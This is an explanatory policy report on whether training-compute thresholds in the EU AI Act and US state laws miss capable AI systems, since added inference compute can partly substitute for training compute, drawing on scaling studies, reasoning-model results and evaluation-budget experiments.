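# Trading inference compute for training compute: do FLOP thresholds miss capable AI systems?

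## What do training-compute thresholds count?

A training-compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, above which the developer takes on extra duties such as notifying a regulator or reporting safety incidents. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. All three are based on the assumption that a model trained with more computation will be more capable, and so more worth watching. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described how computation used to run a finished model can partly replace computation used to train it. A model below a threshold might therefore perform like one above it if its operator is willing to pay for more computation when running it.

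### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, a developer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Most of this work has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer prompts, and it does not change the weights.

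Training and inference both use floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP measures a total, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would take the same time to perform 10^26. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), where 1 OOM is a factor of 10 and 2 OOM is a factor of 100. The European and Californian thresholds are 1 OOM apart.

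For many language models a short formula gives the training total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two are for running the model forward over the token and four are for calculating how to adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward part. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about fifty billion times less than the European threshold. Across hundreds of millions of users, aggregate inference compute can still exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. But the compute used on a given problem, rather than the aggregate, affects how well a system handles that problem, so "inference compute" in this report means the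 amount per request unless qualified as aggregate.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The case for the metric starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls in a regular way as developers increase training compute along with parameters and data. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on real tasks, though much less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, for example, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but they concede that all three correlations are loose. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can absorb the damage, neither of which has much to do with FLOP.

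The great practical advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before a model exists, because a large run can need tens of thousands of chips and they budget for it in advance. A regulator who relies on test results has to wait until the model has been built. A cloud company can also confirm the total afterwards from how many chips its customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design.

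Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates assume what they call a rather optimistic rental price and exclude staff costs. Such costs mostly keep university groups and small companies below the thresholds without their having to think about them, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

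Their remaining argument, and the most important one here, is that training compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark without losing much, but cutting training compute while using the same algorithms produces a weaker model. This argument holds as long as everyone runs their models the same way, but it is much less reliable if a developer can train less and make up the difference with more inference compute.

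Heim and Koessler do discuss another way for capable systems to fall below a threshold, which is algorithmic progress. Better training methods deliver the same capability for fewer operations, and Heim and Koessler treat this as the natural advance of the field, not as circumvention. These methods make the model itself stronger for the compute used to train it, and the model may take little compute to run. Heavy use of inference compute can also put a capable system below the threshold, but it leaves the weights unchanged and increases the compute needed for each answer.

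### A filter for scrutiny

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they would use thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Crossing a threshold would trigger only fairly light duties, such as notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results would determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, calling the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

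In a 2024 critique, Sara Hooker doubts that the link between compute and risk is stable enough even for this. Heim and Koessler reply that any weakening would probably be gradual, leaving regulators time to adjust.

If a compute threshold is used only as a first filter, it does little harm when it catches a harmless model. The developer does some paperwork and the evaluators find nothing alarming. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is required to evaluate models below the threshold. FLOP is a poor measure of risk, but that alone settles little about whether the filter works. The filter fails when capable models fall below the threshold, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

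### The rules as of December 2026

| Law | Line | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security of the weights and safety-test results | Revoked January 2025 |
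| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | For developers with revenue above $500 million, a published safety framework and incident reports | In force; signed 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier-developer duties, with the same $500 million revenue test | Enacted; amended version signed 27 March 2026 |

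The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP after the Digital Omnibus amendments. Until its provider shows otherwise, a model above the threshold counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its case. It cannot win that case by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission regards a controlled risk as still a risk. But the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so a provider just above 10^25 should have a stronger case each year.

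The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, when it finds that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that this route is meant for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary. Enforcement has begun, and according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

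The US federal training-compute threshold lasted about fifteen months. President Biden set it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the newer Executive Order 14409 instead calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems are "covered frontier models".

The states have stuck to compute thresholds. New York's figures match California's, according to the law firm Cooley, cited in Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's legislators seem to have known that their threshold might become inadequate. The California Legislature's *California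 SB 53* (2025) finds that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers far more models than a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI, in figures that Rijo cites, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

### Which inference counts

The EU's definition of training compute includes some inference. The preamble to the AI Act (*Recital 111*, European Commission edition) extends the total to all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", including synthetic data generation. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates through inference.

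The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give detailed counting rules. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission follows them in enforcement. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, they should count the compute used to generate it, including any data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10  counts the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning ought to count, because the weight updates depend on those answers.

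The exclusions are substantial:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

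Providers must estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total afterwards. An error of 30%, or about a tenth of an order of magnitude, is acceptable.

Executive Order 14110 counted only pre-training and post-training compute, leaving out synthetic data generation, according to a 2025 article Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. The omission has probably made little difference so far. For Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of synthetic data, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Counting it raises the total by around 0.1 orders of magnitude, which matters only for a model already close to a threshold. California's definition, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes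 it, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and does not mention synthetic data.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, which is less than any of these count. This was partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute, and partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep measuring. The first reason has since weakened. By 2025, Epoch AI and its co-authors expected that training for reasoning could soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models.

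Inference that serves users doesn't count toward any of the thresholds in the table. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, the revoked Biden order and the UK's voluntary arrangements and found that none of them attached a duty to inference. The state thresholds also apply to operations spent on training. A separate provision of the Biden order came closest to covering inference, because it required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and such clusters can run models as well as train them. But the duty came from owning the hardware, regardless of how it was used.

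As a result, the same computation may or may not count, depending on how its output is used. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a hard mathematics problem 100 times and keeps the ten best solutions as private training data for its successor. Under the European rules, all 100 attempts count toward the successor's total. If a customer instead pays for 100 attempts at the same problem and receives the best one, the chips perform the same operations, but none of them count. The EU's rules for companies that build on other people's models do not change this. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right only if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and running a model does not modify it, however much compute is used.

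The same set of weights can therefore perform at different levels, although its training compute is fixed. It can answer at once, write out pages of working first, or make a thousand attempts from which a checking program picks one that passes. If training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model is below the European threshold in all three cases.

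## How much training compute did the 2023 analysis say inference could replace?

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that a single technique can usually save about 1 OOM of training compute if inference compute increases by somewhat more than 1 OOM. Combining techniques might save 2 or 3 OOM. On the few tasks where a computer can easily check answers, they thought one technique could save 3 OOM. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this tradeoff, and they vary considerably by technique and task.

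### Curves of equal performance

On a chart of training compute against inference compute per answer, both in orders of magnitude, each point represents a system. A curve through all the systems that do equally well at a task shows how much more inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute.

The curves are roughly L-shaped. Along either arm, adding more of one kind of compute, training or inference, saves almost none of the other. The useful trades are around the bend, and Villalobos and Atkinson measured the length of that part of the curve, which they called the "span of efficient exchange". It covers the points where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1, meaning that cutting one kind of compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude raises the other by less than 0.6 orders of magnitude.

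This cutoff is generous, because at a steady 6 to 1, cutting training compute tenfold would require a millionfold increase in inference compute. The summary table shows that the average rate across each span is far better. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later reprinted the same figures.

| Technique | Effect at equal performance | Longest span, training | Longest span, inference |
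|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | More training, less inference | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM |
| Pruning | More training, less inference | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Less training, more inference | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
| Resampling, expensive checking | Less training, more inference | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM |
| Resampling, cheap checking | Less training, more inference | 3 OOM | 6 OOM |
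| Chain of thought | Less training, more inference | No estimate | No estimate |

### Making a model cheaper to run

Overtraining departs from the compute-optimal recipe that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 and used for their model Chinchilla. The recipe increases the amount of data in proportion to the size of the model. A developer who overtrains chooses a smaller model and compensates with much more data. Training takes more compute, but the finished model uses less for every token it reads or writes. Meta trained its LLaMA models this way, on far more text than the recipe recommends for their size.

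Villalobos and Atkinson give two figures for overtraining. In their overview, matching Chinchilla with 1 OOM less inference takes 2 OOM more training. In their table, 1.2 OOM more training reduces inference by 0.7 OOM. The table covers only the efficient part of the curve, while the Chinchilla example moves farther along it and seems to pass the 6-to-1 cutoff, beyond which extra training reduces inference very little. That would explain why the Chinchilla example needs more training for each OOM of inference saved.

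Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to a model's output. The pruned model needs fewer operations per token, but reaching a given quality takes more initial training. Pruning can reduce inference compute by about 1 OOM in exchange for about 1 OOM more training compute, and the tradeoff is slightly better for larger models. Epoch AI later added distillation as another way to reduce inference compute by using more training compute.

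Overtraining and pruning add training compute, which pushes a model towards a legal threshold. A developer who would normally overtrain could skip it to try to stay under the threshold, but the resulting model would be larger and take more compute to run. Skipping overtraining saves training compute only down to the compute-optimal point. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM used neither overtraining nor pruning, so their developers could not have saved training compute this way.

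### Getting more from the same weights

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. Before choosing a move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to prioritize branches. Searching a larger tree takes more computation and usually finds a better move, without changing the network's weights.

The evidence here comes from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, who trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones took networks at different stages of training on a 9-by-9 board and had them search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. With ten times more training compute, a player needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during the game to play equally well, so 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute was equivalent to about 1.2 OOM of inference compute. This trade-off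 held until the tree shrank to a single node.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training, and was surprised that one replaced the other so easily. Jones suggests that this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position. This reasoning is general, but the experiment was small. Its largest training budgets were around 10^17 FLOP, a hundred million times below the European threshold. Hex also has exact rules and a perfect strategy. When play is close to perfect, the span shrinks to almost nothing, because a player that rarely errs gains little from looking further ahead.

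Resampling is a simpler technique, in which the model attempts the same problem many times and the operator keeps the best attempt. The main data come from AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system that writes large numbers of candidate programs for competition problems and filters them. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that AlphaCode could keep its performance with 1 order of magnitude (OOM) less training compute if it used 1.5 OOM more inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives nearly the same rate, with ten times as many samples helping about as much as five times the training compute.

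If a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP but trains with only 10^24, then at AlphaCode's rate it needs 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much inference compute on every problem. Work that would have taken a minute of chip time takes about half an hour, which many customers would accept for a hard problem with a valuable answer.

Resampling can replace more training compute when good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. If checking takes a lot of effort, or a wrong answer does harm, the system can make only a few attempts, and resampling replaces at most about 1 OOM of training. If a program can test each attempt and failures do no harm, the operator can keep generating until one passes. Code with automatic tests and formal mathematical proofs are the standard examples. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that 6 OOM of inference could replace 3 OOM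 of training. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would match the original's performance by using a million times as much compute per problem.

The 2023 analysis advises skepticism about this last estimate because it extrapolates over many orders of magnitude. The analysis also says that probably few economically relevant tasks would qualify. But its short list of plausible exceptions includes chip design and hacking, and hacking is one of the abilities that regulators worry about most. A rare exception like hacking matters more for a safety threshold than for an economic forecast.

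With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step uses extra tokens, and later steps can build on earlier ones. Villalobos and Atkinson could not draw a curve for it because in 2023 operators could choose whether to use it but could not smoothly vary the amount. Operators can now do so with reasoning models.

### Why the savings do not simply add up

The savings in the table, such as 1 OOM from tree search and another from resampling, can't simply be added up to a total of 5 or 6 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson found cases in which two techniques together saved as much as the sum of their separate savings, but they regarded these as special. Techniques combine poorly when they reduce the same inefficiency. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so using one leaves less for the other to remove. Overtraining and tree search combine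 well because one changes the model and the other changes how the operator uses it.

A third technique will usually overlap with one of the first two, so the 2023 analysis puts the limit for combinations at 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, except on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Even this may be too high for some tasks, because tree search and chain of thought mostly help with problems that break down into steps, and many tasks don't.

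Two orders of magnitude is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, ignoring improvements in algorithms. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that, on some tasks, an operator could use GPT-4 to imitate a model larger than any that existed at the time.

Later authors have turned these results into rules of thumb. Pistillo and Villalobos say that 2 to 3 OOM of inference beyond the compute-optimal level saves about 2 OOM of training, after which performance usually reaches a plateau. For mathematics and coding they give 5 to 6 OOM of inference for 3 to 4 OOM of training, which is slightly more favourable than the original estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses a formula:

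equivalent training compute = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the training compute, ι is the factor by which the operator multiplies inference compute, and m is the exchange rate, which *GATE* takes to be between 1 and 2. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is run with 100 times the usual inference compute. It performs like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP if m is 2, or 10^26 if m is 1. These figures match the European and Californian thresholds respectively, but the developer's records would still list 10^24 FLOP of training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later compared reasoning models and found a rate of about 1.4, which is within *GATE*'s range.

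The formula holds only up to a maximum value of ι. Beyond that, *GATE* assumes that running the trained model for longer won't enable it to do a task that is too complex for it, and that only a larger training run will help.

### Capability against scale of deployment

Whether anyone would want to make this exchange depends on how often they plan to run the model. Villalobos and Atkinson start from a rule that one forward pass, which processes or produces a single token, takes roughly the square root of the FLOP used in training. The rule follows from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. In compute-optimal training, the data D grow in proportion to the parameters P, so training compute C grows with the square of P. The compute for a forward pass grows only in proportion to P. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 per forward pass, so its training used as much compute as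 about a trillion forward passes. Real models can deviate widely from this rule.

A popular product can run far more than a trillion forward passes. If 300 million people each send one 1,000-token query a day for a year, the model runs about 110 trillion forward passes. Training a model of GPT-3's size compute-optimally takes 3.5 trillion tokens, each of which needs about three times as much compute as a token at inference, so the training run uses as much compute as about 10 trillion forward passes. A year of service therefore uses about ten times as much compute as the training run.

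A company in this position should use more compute for training and less for each answer. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for aggregate inference. If 1 OOM of training replaces 1 OOM of inference, the developer can use 10 units for each and serve the same users equally well with a total of 20 instead of 101. If α OOM of inference replace β OOM of training, total compute is lowest when training takes a share α/(α + β) of it. At AlphaCode's rate, that share is 60%. At any plausible rate, the best split keeps training and inference compute within a factor of ten of each other.

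The same calculation favours the opposite choice for a developer with few problems to solve. Training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the smaller model then needs 32 times as much compute per problem. If an ordinary answer from the larger model has 1,000 tokens at about 10^12 FLOP each, the smaller model uses an extra 3 × 10^16 FLOP per problem, which cancels the saving after roughly 300 million problems. A public chatbot with 300 million daily users would reach that number in a day if each asked one question, but a laboratory with 100,000 hard problems would cut its total compute by almost 90%.

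Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to release versions to the public that are cheap to run, while substantially more capable versions of the same models could exist for internal use, such as speeding up a company's own AI research, or for a small number of customers. They asked policymakers to consider this possibility in any proposal to control dangerous capabilities. Ideas under discussion at the time included a moratorium on training runs above a certain size and licences for large models. Villalobos later helped draft a proposal to count some inference towards the legal thresholds.

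The extra compute needed to run these stronger versions limits the danger. With a fixed number of chips, an operator who uses 100 times as much compute on each request can serve only a hundredth as many requests. This gives some protection against misuse that needs millions of good answers, but very little against misuse that needs only one, such as a working attack on a particular piece of software.

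How much stronger the hidden version can be depends on where the public version is on the curve. For the leading models of 2023, this was partly guesswork because OpenAI and Google had disclosed little about GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Villalobos and Atkinson placed both models near the low-inference end because companies with many users have good reason to keep them there. That would leave plenty of room to add inference. A model that already searches, resamples and reasons at length has much less room.

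## What have reasoning models shown about the exchange?

Measurements since 2024 roughly support the 2023 estimate that cutting training compute tenfold requires a little more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. On one science benchmark, models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. The exchange works best on problems the smaller model can already solve some of the time and mostly fails on the hardest ones.

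### Experiments before reasoning models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling alone improves a model's results. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. At least one attempt passed on 56% of the problems, compared with 15.9% for a single attempt and 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. With five attempts, the model solved 29.6% of the problems, compared with 24% for one attempt by GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

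Without an automatic test, most of this benefit disappeared. When Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, attempted problems from the MATH benchmark 100 times each, at least one attempt was correct for 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, this rose to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

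Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on training or inference. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The two had equal budgets for training and inference together, so whatever the small model saved in training it could use for searching and revising. If training takes Dₚ tokens and all later use takes Dᵢ tokens, a model competing with one M times larger can multiply its inference compute by

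M + 3 × (Dₚ / Dᵢ) × (M − 1)

With M at 14, this comes to about 260 when use is light (0.16 inference tokens for each training token) and about 16 when use is heavy (22 for each training token). The small model did better on easy and medium questions when use was light, but the larger model did better on more of them when use was heavy. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little at any budget. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the small model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, so it almost never got these questions right.

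### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% in one attempt, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its combined capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

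OpenAI's o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on science and math tests, and the extra training compute seems to have been small. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, an increase of less than about 0.04 orders of magnitude. OpenAI has not published which base model it used or how much compute the reasoning training took.

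Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gains from reasoning as an equivalent increase in training compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would take about nine times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o. Their estimates for several models on three mathematics and science benchmarks centre on a factor of 10, but range from 1 to 100.

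That tenfold gain combines reinforcement learning, which generally counts towards the thresholds, with longer thinking, which does not. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to each after testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off. However, even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the apparent training gain came from extra inference.

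In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and measured how far below that line the previous model scored. That gap is what reinforcement learning added for answers of equal length, and the rest of the gain came from longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
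|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer thinking used up to 30 times as many tokens. The figures come from one pair of models, and they depend on the assumption that Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet on the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. The split can also be misleading, because the older model had not been trained to use 30 times as many tokens productively. A small amount of training, which counts towards a threshold, made it useful to spend much more compute on inference, which does not count.

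Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the estimate cautiously because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few points. Developers have probably found more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning since then.

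### The exchange rate in published test results

In August 2026 Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to estimate the exchange rate from public data. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, records the score and total tokens for each benchmark run. Ruiloba Portilla matched these with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, sorted the runs on four benchmarks into eight bands by token use, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

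Returns to additional tokens diminished in every half-year release period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and the best-scoring run generally used more tokens than in earlier periods, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend across periods. Because the data compare different models, some of which may produce needlessly long outputs, they do not show where any particular model stops improving. They also cover only single runs, without resampling.

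Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by training compute. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the benchmark, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

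The rate in FLOP is probably lower still, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. If both groups were compute-optimal, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the compute, or 0.7 OOM. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that parameter ratio, almost exactly 1 OOM of inference compute replaces 1 OOM of training compute. Very long chains of thought raise the inference figure somewhat, because each new token takes more compute as the preceding text gets longer.

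A bigger uncertainty is that the models differ in age and training method as well as in training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixtyfold each year. If so, seven months of better methods would make up for the whole tenfold difference between the two groups. Inference would look like a better substitute than it is if the models with less training compute were mostly newer, and a worse one if they were mostly older. Training compute for most closed models is also only estimated by outsiders. The 1.2 OOM figure comes from a single score on a single benchmark, although Ruiloba Portilla found a similar gap of about 1 OOM on a test of reasoning over long documents.

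### Tasks where a smaller model falls behind

Comparing the two gpt-oss models avoids the problem of age, because OpenAI released them on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the smaller about 5.5 × 10^23, so both are below the European threshold. The larger model scored better at any given token budget, but how much each gained from thinking longer depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service work, the smaller model gained more.

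The larger gpt-oss model generally gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks, though each slope is based on only two settings, low and high effort. Ruiloba Portilla concludes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest the opposite, because if the larger model gains more from each extra token, extra tokens will not help the smaller one catch up.

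Earlier experiments fit this reading. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, and none solved any of them. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same tasks. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. Snell and colleagues similarly expected inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked, including GeoBench, which involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

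*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from MATH if it searches well. The search relies on a second model that scores the steps of each solution, and the best search method depends heavily on which scoring model is used. OpenAI had already remarked in 2024 that frontier models did too well on MATH for it to distinguish between them. The result is good evidence that a tiny model can catch up on high-school competition problems, but little evidence about research mathematics or hacking.

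### How much a score depends on the token budget

An apparent plateau can also come from the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) investigated this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment used three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), with five runs per task under each of two conditions. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run and had the model summarise its earlier work when the text grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers. It was told whether each answer was right under one condition, and only that the answer had been saved under the other.

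| Benchmark | Usual token budget, at most | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
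| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. On HealthBench, scores barely improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. On TerminalBench, by contrast, the budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

The results for hacking are more worrying for a regulator. McFadyen and colleagues used separate data from ten models on 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. These results are consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 paper, which listed hacking as a possible exception to the usual limits on the exchange.

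The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. Someone who couldn't check the answers would do worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Operators rarely have such feedback outside code and formal proofs.

Results also depend on how an operator uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where longer runs had hardly helped. On FrontierMath it barely helped on average, and the three newest models did slightly worse than with one long run. Newer models gained less from resampling on all five benchmarks, so the rates that Villalobos and Atkinson took from AlphaCode may not apply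 to them. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty tested eight open models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) and likewise found that no method was always best.

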